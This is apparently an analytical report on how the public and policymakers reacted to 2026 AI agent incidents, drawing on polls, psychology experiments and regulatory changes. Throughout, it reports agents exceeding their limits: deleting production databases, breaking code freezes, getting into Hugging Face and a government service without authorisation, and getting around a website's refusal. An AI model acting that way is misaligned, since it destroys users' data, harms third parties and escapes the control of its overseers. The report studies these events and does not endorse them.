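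Quinnipiac also asked which concerned people more, and 52 percent chose "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" while 33 percent chose "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity". Two percent volunteered that neither would happen, and 12 percent gave no opinion. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, concluded that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others.

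The 19-point gap is too large to be due to chance in a national poll of normal size. But "much more" describes how many people chose each answer, not how strongly they felt. Someone who is terrified of both dangers and narrowly chose human misuse counts the same as someone who chose it because they think autonomous agents are a fantasy. The published results have no category for people who were equally concerned about both. Roser warns that the answers a poll offers can change its result considerably. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer to a question about AI, 37 percent chose it.

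The 73 percent does not support the claim either. The survival question did not specify whether the AI would be acting on its own, so someone who fears a government will use AI to design a weapon could truthfully answer "very concerned".

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, though another worry about the models was more common. This fits Quinnipiac's result. Many of the people who chose human misuse probably fear autonomous agents too, but less.

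### Why people might choose "humans"

Concern about a danger depends partly on how likely it seems. Most people have probably heard of AI-assisted scams and fake images, and far fewer know anyone whose agent deleted a database. So they could worry more about misuse overall and still find a single accident by an agent more frightening than a single scam that did as much harm.

Some people may also have chosen the human option because they distrust AI companies. In the same poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in those companies' leaders. Someone angry that OpenAI ran hacking tests without adequate monitoring could reasonably count that as humans using AI to do harm, although no human told the agents to break into Hugging Face. Quinnipiac's two options do not clearly separate a criminal who misuses an agent from a company that releases an unsafe one.

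Other people may have chosen "humans" because they doubt that AI can act on its own. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,519 American adults conducted for the University of Wisconsin-Madison in October 2025. In it, 41.5 percent at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", a third disagreed, and the rest took neither side. Someone who believes this would see humans as the only real danger of the two that Quinnipiac offered.

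That belief does not predict how someone who holds it would react to the deletion at PocketOS. They might be more shocked than most people, because it contradicts what they thought AI could do. Or they might assume that somebody must have ordered it and try to find out who.

The Wisconsin survey is weak evidence about agents. It took place before all the 2026 incidents, and it described generative AI to respondents as a tool for creating images, text or music. The answers were also not very consistent. About 65 percent of respondents agreed that generative AI should be "held responsible for the consequences of its decisions", and 41.5 percent agreed that AI only follows orders, so at least 6 or 7 percent must have agreed with both statements. Some of them may have been thinking of the company behind the AI.

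### The fear of losing control

The best argument that a machine acting on its own is more disturbing is that people have less control over it. A person who misuses AI has a familiar motive, such as money or revenge. Police can catch him, and the threat of prison may deter others. An agent that deletes a database while fixing a login problem has no comparable motive, and no threat will deter it. A company can also try to keep criminals out, but it has to give a coding agent access to something valuable to get much use from it.

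There is good evidence that people want humans to stay in control of AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October 2026 poll in which about 8 in 10 American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many said the same of protecting the country's workers, so losing control of AI does not stand out as a special fear. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* adds that people are more open to AI helping with some high-stakes decisions than to AI making them alone.

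One possible explanation for this preference is that machines seem to lack a full human mind, one that can feel as well as think. Bigman and Gray (2018) linked this impression to people's aversion to machines making moral decisions. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) similarly argues that people are outraged when a machine with no understanding of fairness makes decisions that matter to someone's life, but the argument isn't based on an experiment.

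In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues measured unease about a machine being in charge separately from the reaction to harm. Participants first read that a technology company screened job applications with either an algorithm or a human specialist. Before anything had gone wrong, outrage at the company averaged 24 on a scale from 0 to 100 if it used the algorithm and 11 if it used the specialist.

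They then learned that the screening had systematically marked women down. Outrage rose by about 41 points to 65 for the company with the algorithm, and by about 49 points to 60 for the other. The difference between the final scores is small enough to be due to chance. The machine's role therefore bothered people somewhat before it did any damage, but its discrimination then added less outrage than the same discrimination by a person.

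The same may be true of coding agents. PocketOS may disturb readers partly because a company gave software unsupervised access to its production data, which they would dislike even if the software had done its job. But the starting level of outrage was only 24 points out of 100, so this unease seems mild compared with the reaction to actual harm.

### Outrage at algorithms and at people

The rest of the research by Bigman and colleagues goes against the claim more clearly. In their main experiment, 770 people read about the same discrimination against women, by either a self-learning AI system or a human specialist, and rated how angry, outraged and disgusted they were. Their ratings averaged 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the human.

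The gap in outrage had a Cohen's d of 0.42, meaning the difference between the two averages was 0.42 times the spread of individual answers. The typical reader of the story about the human was more outraged than roughly two-thirds of the people who read about the algorithm. If the two stories had provoked equal outrage, that share would have been half.

Bigman and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in five replications and in a sample of technology workers.

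| Participants | Discrimination by | How much weaker the outrage at the algorithm was (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,503, quasi-representative UK sample | Gender | 0.26 |
| 770, US, main experiment | Gender | 0.42 |
| 241 | Age | 0.34 |
| 241 | Gender | 0.46 |
| 240 | Race | 0.39 |
| 155 technology workers, Norway | Gender | 0.34 |
| 122 | Race | 0.80 |

The gap was smallest in the largest sample and largest in the smallest, which often happens when small studies overestimate an effect. The UK figure of 0.26 is probably the safest estimate for the general public. In the main experiment, a first sample of 240 people did not show a significant difference, so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more, and the difference was significant in the larger sample. This alone would be a reason to doubt the result, but the replications make it unlikely to be a fluke.

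Bigman and colleagues think the gap in outrage comes from perceived motive. Participants saw the algorithm as less prejudiced than the human, and the gap disappeared when the researchers controlled for this difference. That is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the experiment didn't vary perceived prejudice independently.

Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) report a contrary result in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*. Across four studies, 1,252 people saw an algorithm as *more* motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Bigman also worked on the project that found weaker outrage, so the disagreement is not between rival groups of researchers. That finding has more data behind it, and the contrary one comes from a conference poster. Still, people evidently do not always see machines as free of bad motives.

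### Do these results apply to agents?

Bigman and colleagues answer this question only in part, because they compared an algorithm with a human who did the same thing, not with a human using AI as a tool. If outrage depends on seeing ill will, as they suggest, a criminal who orders an agent to wipe a database should provoke more outrage than an agent that wipes it while fixing a bug, because only the criminal clearly means harm.

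Some reasons for going easy on an algorithm would not apply to a deleted database. *For Me or Against Me?* finds that people react less negatively to an unfavourable decision about themselves when it comes from AI, because they assume the AI was fairer than a human would have been. A rejected applicant can believe the software judged her objectively, but Crane could hardly see the deletion of his customers' bookings that way, since it was a mistake with no possible merit.

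The study of Norwegian technology workers provides the best hint that people's outrage can change without their fear changing. Participants read that either a human specialist or a program had been given "ultimate power" over hiring at their own company and had penalised women. On a seven-point scale, their outrage was 6.2 at the program and 6.6 at the specialist, but how worried and concerned they said they would be did not differ significantly between the two versions. With only 155 people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in worry in either direction. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that a machine's lack of malice makes people less angry without making them feel any safer.

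### How one failure affects trust in other systems

An accident caused by one agent may also make people distrust others. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies, with 3,724 people, about failures in government services such as the allocation of benefits. An AI system's mistake made people doubt another AI system more than an official's mistake made them doubt another official.

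Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, studied immoral behaviour rather than errors. In the first of their two experiments, with 720 people, the wrongdoer was either a chatbot or a human assistant. Participants thought worse of that assistant and also saw its whole group, chatbot assistants or human assistants, as less moral and less deserving of moral concern. This happened with humans as well as chatbots. Across both experiments, though, one AI's wrongdoing led people to judge AIs more harshly than one person's wrongdoing led them to judge people, which Manoli and colleagues describe as a double standard.

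These findings could support the claim in a way the outrage studies don't. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write scam emails, a reader learns mainly that the fraudster is dishonest. If a coding agent deletes a database during routine work, the reader has reason to wonder about every coding agent, including their own. An accident could therefore cause wider and longer-lasting fear than misuse that causes the same loss. But misuse can also cause general fear, because any criminal can obtain the same tool. Neither group of researchers compared an accident with misuse.

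Generalizing in this way is partly sensible. Thousands of customers may use copies of one model, so a fault in one copy is evidence about the others, whereas one clerk's carelessness is little evidence about the next clerk. But Qu, Zhang and colleagues found that the same model can behave very differently in two coding products, so people can also generalize too far.

### Why confessions unsettle readers

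Lemkin's and Crane's agents wrote long first-person admissions after deleting data. The admissions are poor evidence of why the agents acted, but they can still unsettle a reader.

Crane's agent wrote "I violated every principle I was given", which, unlike an ordinary error message, suggests that it knew the rules when it broke them. Stuart and Kneer's work on the farm robot suggests that people can accept quite literally that a machine knows things. Readers may therefore conclude that the agent broke the rules knowingly, which people usually judge more harshly than breaking them in ignorance.

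The apology is strange for a different reason. When an employee admits a serious mistake and lists the rules she broke, her manager has some grounds to expect her to be more careful, but an agent's admission gives no such assurance. Lemkin's agent, for example, went on to break another code freeze. It is reasonable to be alarmed that its admission had no visible effect on what it did next.

This argument conflicts somewhat with the argument about control. In one, an agent is frightening because it has no human motive to understand, and in the other, because it seems to have a mind. The Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked" gives a very human motive. Some readers might find that less frightening than no explanation, because panic is familiar, and others will find it funny. But if perceived motives matter as much as Bigman and colleagues think, the statement might add outrage to fear.

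The closest evidence is about blame. In experiments summarised by Scimex, people who saw an AI as having a more human-like mind tended to blame it more. But Lima and colleagues found that when an AI gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, participants put more blame on its developer and user, not on the AI. They may have thought the AI was repeating a prejudice it could not itself hold.

If confessions work the same way, publishing one would mostly harm the company that sold the agent, as Crane seems to have intended. But explaining a decision is different from apologizing for an accident. Lima and colleagues also measured blame, so their result doesn't show whether a confession makes readers more afraid.

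What an agent writes before it acts may be more disturbing than any apology it writes afterward, and with better reason, because no angry user prompted it. An OpenAI agent questioned whether it was "ethical" to get around a government website's refusal, then got around it anyway.

### Comparing an accident and misuse at equal harm

None of these polls and experiments measures whether people are more disturbed by an autonomous agent's accident or by deliberate misuse that causes the same damage. Carro and Lagnado's bank experiments come closest, because the loss was the same in every version, but their participants did not rate fear or outrage.

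A better experiment would independently vary whether the AI or a human chose the destructive step and whether a human meant harm. Every participant could read that a small car rental firm lost three months of bookings and got them back after two days, with only the cause differing between versions.

| | No human meant harm | A human meant harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Human chose the deletion** | An employee names the wrong database, and the agent deletes it as instructed | A former employee orders the agent to delete the database |
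| **AI chose the deletion** | An employee asks for a bug fix, and the agent deletes the database | A former employee asks the agent to "cause trouble", and it chooses to delete the database |

People usually compare the bottom-left story with the top-right one, which differ both in whether the AI chose to act and in whether a person meant harm. Including the other two stories would show how much each factor affects how disturbed people are.

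Participants would rate fear and outrage separately. For outrage, the researchers could reuse the questions about anger, outrage and disgust at the actions, so that participants don't have to decide whether a machine is a proper target for anger. For fear, they could ask how uneasy the story made people and whether something similar could happen to them. They should also ask people how common they think each kind of event is. The main weakness of the Quinnipiac comparison is that it can't show whether people fear misuse more because they think it is worse or because they expect more of it.

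If the claim is right about fear, each bottom story should frighten people more than the story above it. Outrage could easily follow a different pattern, with the two stories on the right provoking more of it than the two on the left, whoever chose the deletion. Whether autonomous machines are more disturbing would then depend on whether "disturbing" refers to fear or outrage.

If the true difference is as small as the one in the UK replication, a study would need about 230 people per story, or some 930 for all four, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it when comparing two stories. Testing whether the effect of the AI's choice depends on human malice would take several times as many people.

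The same experiment could test the effect of a confession by the agent. Half of the readers of each story would see a plain log of the commands, and the other half would see the same facts in a first-person admission by the agent. Both texts would have to mention the same broken rules, so that they differed only in voice. Researchers could question participants again a week later, and ask whether they had changed what their own software was allowed to do, to help distinguish lasting fear from brief surprise.

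## Have these incidents held public attention or changed any rules?

The companies whose products had failed made the fastest changes. Replit announced separate databases for development and production within days of wiping Lemkin's data, and Railway extended its deletion delay the same week PocketOS lost its bookings. Governments have moved more slowly, and American states had mostly written their laws on reporting AI incidents before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Polls from before and after that month show no clear jump in public concern.

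### Focusing events

In political science, a "focusing event" is a sudden, visible harm that pushes a problem onto the public and political agenda. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, arguing that statistics about a problem often fail to get officials' attention until a crisis gives them "a little push". *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out a narrower definition than Kingdon's loose one, which Thomas Birkland, one of the paper's authors, proposed in 1997. By Birkland's definition, the event is sudden and fairly rare. It harms a particular place or group, or reveals that such harm is possible, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

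Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events, because nobody can know in advance which will have much effect. In Kingdon's theory, an opportunity for new policy arises when a problem has attention, somebody has a solution ready and the political mood is favourable. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also capture attention but seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on bitterly contested issues, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem to keep others off the agenda.

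They also cite research which found that single events tend not to open such opportunities, but that experience of several usually does. A new law doesn't prove that anyone has learned much, since many laws passed after disasters only increase funding for existing programmes.

The Hugging Face intrusion fits Birkland's definition fairly well. It happened over one weekend and harmed an identifiable company, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described it as the first publicly known attack of its kind by an autonomous AI system. Hugging Face published its account within days. Several later disclosures fit less well because the companies knew long before the public did. An OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics service in June, but Australian authorities heard about it about three months later. News that old, from a company that has already announced its own fixes,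 is probably less shocking than Crane's account of PocketOS, which he posted the day after the deletion.

### How long did people pay attention?

DeLeo and colleagues measured attention to disease outbreaks by counting mentions in the *New York Times* and the Congressional Record each quarter from 1995 to 2020. Without a similar count of news stories or internet searches for the agent incidents, attention to them can only be judged roughly, by which outlets covered them and when.

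ABC News and Live Science reported the PocketOS deletion to general readers, and the technology press covered it too. Much of the later discussion was for people who build software, and covered Railway's fix, the scope of access tokens and whether Crane should have supervised his agent. This is unsurprising, because Railway recovered the data after two days and the remaining questions were technical. Engineers and researchers, who are best placed to prevent another such deletion, may have kept discussing the case long after other readers forgot it.

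The Hugging Face intrusion held public attention for longer. About a week after OpenAI admitted its role, a Platformer writer whose fiancé works at Anthropic complained that few people seemed ready to accept what the incident meant. The writer had posted about it on the social network Bluesky and received roughly three kinds of hostile reply. Some people called the attack a marketing stunt to make OpenAI's models look powerful. Others argued that there was nothing to worry about because software has no intentions. Still others said the agents had only reproduced hacker stories from their training data.

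Platformer answered that a company gains little by showing that it can't control its product, and that the victim of a break-in has little reason to care whether the intruder is sentient. Both answers seem right. Angry replies to one journalist are poor evidence of public opinion, though. In a September CBS News poll, most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, so the dismissive view was hardly universal.

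OpenAI's further disclosures in September and October kept the subject in the news. Quinnipiac University Poll mentioned rogue agents at the start of its 30 September announcement. A week later, Ortutay and Sanders wrote that the risk of AI evading human control, "once the stuff of science fiction", was becoming a more pressing concern. The intrusion therefore seems to have held attention for at least two and a half months, but as the first of a series. If OpenAI had disclosed nothing after July, the story might have faded as quickly as the one about PocketOS.

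The 2023 robot death at the South Korean vegetable-packing plant made headlines in Britain and the United States, partly because police compared the victim to a box. Korean reporters treated the Ottogi death in September 2026 mainly as a failure of workplace safety. The labour ministry already had a lockout rule, so the death raised the question of who had broken it, and there was less need for a new one.

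### Polls before and after July 2026

The Quinnipiac University Poll provides the best comparison because it asked Americans the same question, whether AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, in April 2025, March 2026 and September 2026. Other pollsters asked related questions, but mostly only before July or only after it. Pew Research Center, in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI in the first half of the year. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a similar question from late September. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) tracks whether people feel more concerned than excited, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) tracks whether they think AI does more harm than good.

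| View of AI | Before the July intrusion | After it |
|---|---|---|
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| Developing too fast (three pollsters) | 63% in February 2026 (Pew Research Center), 71% in May 2026 (YouGov) | 64% in September 2026 (Labow) |
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 50% in 2025, 52% in June 2026 | No later figure |
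| More harm than good (Gallup) | 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026, month not given |

Quinnipiac's figure rose before July and later fell by two points. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, and if the September poll had a similar one, the true change between them could be anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three. A large jump in concern is therefore unlikely, but the polls could easily have missed a small one. The question is also a poor measure of reaction to these incidents, because someone could be alarmed by a break-in at Hugging Face and still expect it to make no difference to their daily life.

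The share of people who think AI is advancing too fast shows no jump either, though the polls worded the question differently. In Pew's poll, 16 percent said they were not sure, and 75 percent of those who took a view thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the September poll, nearly everyone chose one of the three answers about speed, so the 64 percent who chose "too fast" should be compared with Pew's 75 percent. The lower figure is only weak evidence of a fall, since some of Pew's unsure respondents might have chosen "about right" if they had had to pick.

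One pollster, YouGov, did report an increase in September under the headline *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), whereas Quinnipiac's trend was flat. People may have become more worried about AI's risks to society while their expectations for their own lives stayed the same. In that case, both results could be correct, and YouGov's question would be more relevant to agents.

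### Other reasons for people to worry

Even a clear rise after July would not show that agents had caused it, because worry about jobs was already growing before the intrusion. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. Pew Research Center found a smaller rise, from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026.

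The age pattern suggests that worry about jobs explains more of the trend than worry about agents does. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who believe AI does more harm than good rose 11 points in a year, the largest rise of any age group, and the share who expect job losses rose 13 points. Pew also found young adults catching up with older groups on both questions, and its fieldwork ended before the intrusion. People starting their careers have an obvious reason to fear for entry-level jobs but no special reason to fear a breach at a company that hosts AI models. This doesn't prove that job fears made young adults more negative about AI, because people who already dislike AI may be quicker to predict that it will destroy jobs.

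Data centers also caused resentment. In March, 65 percent of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their community, and 72 percent of those opponents cited electricity costs. Ortutay and Sanders reported that by October, data centers had become prominent in major races before the midterm elections.

The election may also have made AI more of a party issue. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that since 2023, concern about AI ending humanity has risen from 42 to 61 percent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 percent. An incident that shocked everyone equally would not produce that pattern. But the comparison covers about three years, and the two groups could have reacted differently to the same news.

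Warnings from inside the industry are harder to separate from the incidents. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk, and linked its timing to warnings from industry figures. Leaders of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Some of them may have spoken up because of what their own agents had done. If so, the incidents affected opinion indirectly, and asking people only whether they had heard of Hugging Face would miss that effect.

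Researchers could learn more from a survey that asked the same people the same questions every week. A sharp change in the days after 21 July, when OpenAI admitted its role, would be much better evidence than a difference between March and September. They would also need to check for other AI news in the same week.

### Product changes

Railway's new delay has the clearest link to an incident. The agent's request exposed one gap, and to close it Railway only had to extend an existing delay to another kind of request, which needed nobody else's permission. Replit's separation of databases has a similarly direct link to Lemkin's loss. In Kingdon's terms, a solution was ready in both cases and politics played little part. But the changes protect only those companies' customers, and a different host can still let an agent delete everything at once.

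The Hugging Face intrusion also prompted the chipmaker Nvidia to found the Open Secure AI Alliance within a week of OpenAI's admission, according to Platformer. More than 40 companies and other organizations joined, promising to share open tools for protecting software and agents. They were frustrated that Hugging Face had been unable to use leading American models to analyse the attack and had turned to Chinese ones.

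Platformer saw the alliance mostly as lobbying when open models faced possible new restrictions. In that view, companies that already wanted to protect open models used the intrusion as an example, much as DeLeo and colleagues describe groups promoting their preferred version of a problem. The example was fair because the restrictions did get in the defenders' way, but it shifted attention from how OpenAI lost control of its agents to which models defenders should be able to use. Open models also make misuse harder to stop, because a developer can suspend an attacker's account on its own service but can't recall a model that anyone may download.

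Before the intrusion, OpenAI had already promised in its preparedness framework, a voluntary safety policy, to halt further development of any model with "critical" hacking abilities until suitable safeguards were in place. Such a model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Some AI safety experts argued that the intrusion showed this level of ability, since the agents had used such a flaw. But one successful attack doesn't clearly meet a standard that refers to *many* systems. OpenAI did not respond when Platformer asked whether the model qualified. The company did pause training of its newest models, but a policy it interprets for itself is hard for anyone else to enforce.

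### Investigators, evaluators and state laws

In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency had begun its inquiry that summer and wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). Later that month it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026).

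The inquiry's subject links it fairly firmly to incidents of this kind, but not to any single one. The FTC is using its existing power to examine unfair or deceptive practices, so the subpoenas have not changed any rule. They could still matter a great deal if they force the companies to hand over records that outsiders have not seen.

Outside evaluators have gained more access as well. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that six people from METR would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic had already promised METR wide access to investigate its four intrusions, so the new arrangement is probably closely linked to the incidents.

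OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organizations. The organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. The agreements came about four months after the intrusion and address a weakness, since OpenAI had missed its own warning signs. But they also came a month after Anthropic's announcement, and competition for trust could explain them equally well. Both companies adopted these arrangements voluntarily and could probably end them.

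The state laws have the weakest connection to these incidents. California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, took effect in January 2026, before any of OpenAI's known intrusions. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that from January 2027, large developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

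Illinois legislators almost certainly passed SB 315 by the end of May 2026, when their session normally ends, although the governor signed it in July, the month of the intrusion. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of the largest developers, starting in 2028. The incidents cannot have been the reason for passing these laws, but they may affect how strictly officials apply them or what legislators propose next.

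These laws would also not address some of the recent complaints. The Californian and New York laws require developers to report incidents to the state, so a foreign agency whose files an agent had copied could still wait months to hear from the developer. An intrusion that hurt nobody might not count as a critical incident.

### What the incidents had, and what they lacked

New laws have been slow to follow, even though most Americans want more regulation of AI. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 86 percent said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In March, before the best-known incidents, 74 percent already thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. But voters seldom rank AI among their most important issues, and President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage.

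The kind of harm may matter too. Four features seem likely to help an incident hold public attention or change rules: a named victim, an irreversible loss, a victim who had no part in using the machine, and no obvious human to blame instead. This is a tentative argument based on a handful of cases.

| Case | Named victim | Permanent loss | Bystander harmed | No obvious human culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
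| PocketOS, 2026 | Yes, a company and its founder | No, the data came back | Yes, the rental businesses | Disputed between customer and suppliers |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Yes, a company | Partly, because agents obtained private data | Yes | Nobody ordered it, but OpenAI missed warnings |
| Vegetable-packing plant, 2023 | Little known beyond his age and job | Yes, a death | No, he had come to check the robot | Unclear, possibly human error |

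None of these cases has all four features. The robot did permanent harm by killing someone, but it was an ordinary kind of robot. The agents acted in newer and stranger ways, but the damage they did was mostly repairable or hard to picture. If this argument is right, an agent that permanently erased a hospital's records, and so harmed patients who had never heard of it, would attract far more attention than any incident so far, because the incident would be both strange and serious.

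Other disasters show that sympathy for the victims is not enough to bring about reform, and that having a human culprit does not rule it out. School shootings have named victims, permanent losses and innocent bystanders, yet they seldom lead to new laws. The Exxon Valdez spill did, although its best-known victims were a coastline and its wildlife and many people blamed the ship's captain. In both examples, the political situation beforehand seems to have mattered more.

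The absence of a culprit could also either weaken or strengthen an incident's influence. Campaigners often find it easier to organize against a villain. But DeLeo and colleagues write that events people can present as unforeseeable are consistently influential, because those responsible can blame chance instead of their own failures. OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion "unprecedented", which fits that kind of account, but its staff had seen forbidden internet access in May. Companies will find it harder to call such incidents unforeseeable as more of them happen.

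In YouGov's September poll, 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, a division that can block legislation even after a shocking incident. However, Labow reports that similar shares of both parties want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, while they differ more over the environment and competition with other countries. A bill limited to how companies test and supervise agents might therefore have a better chance after the next serious incident than a broad law on AI.
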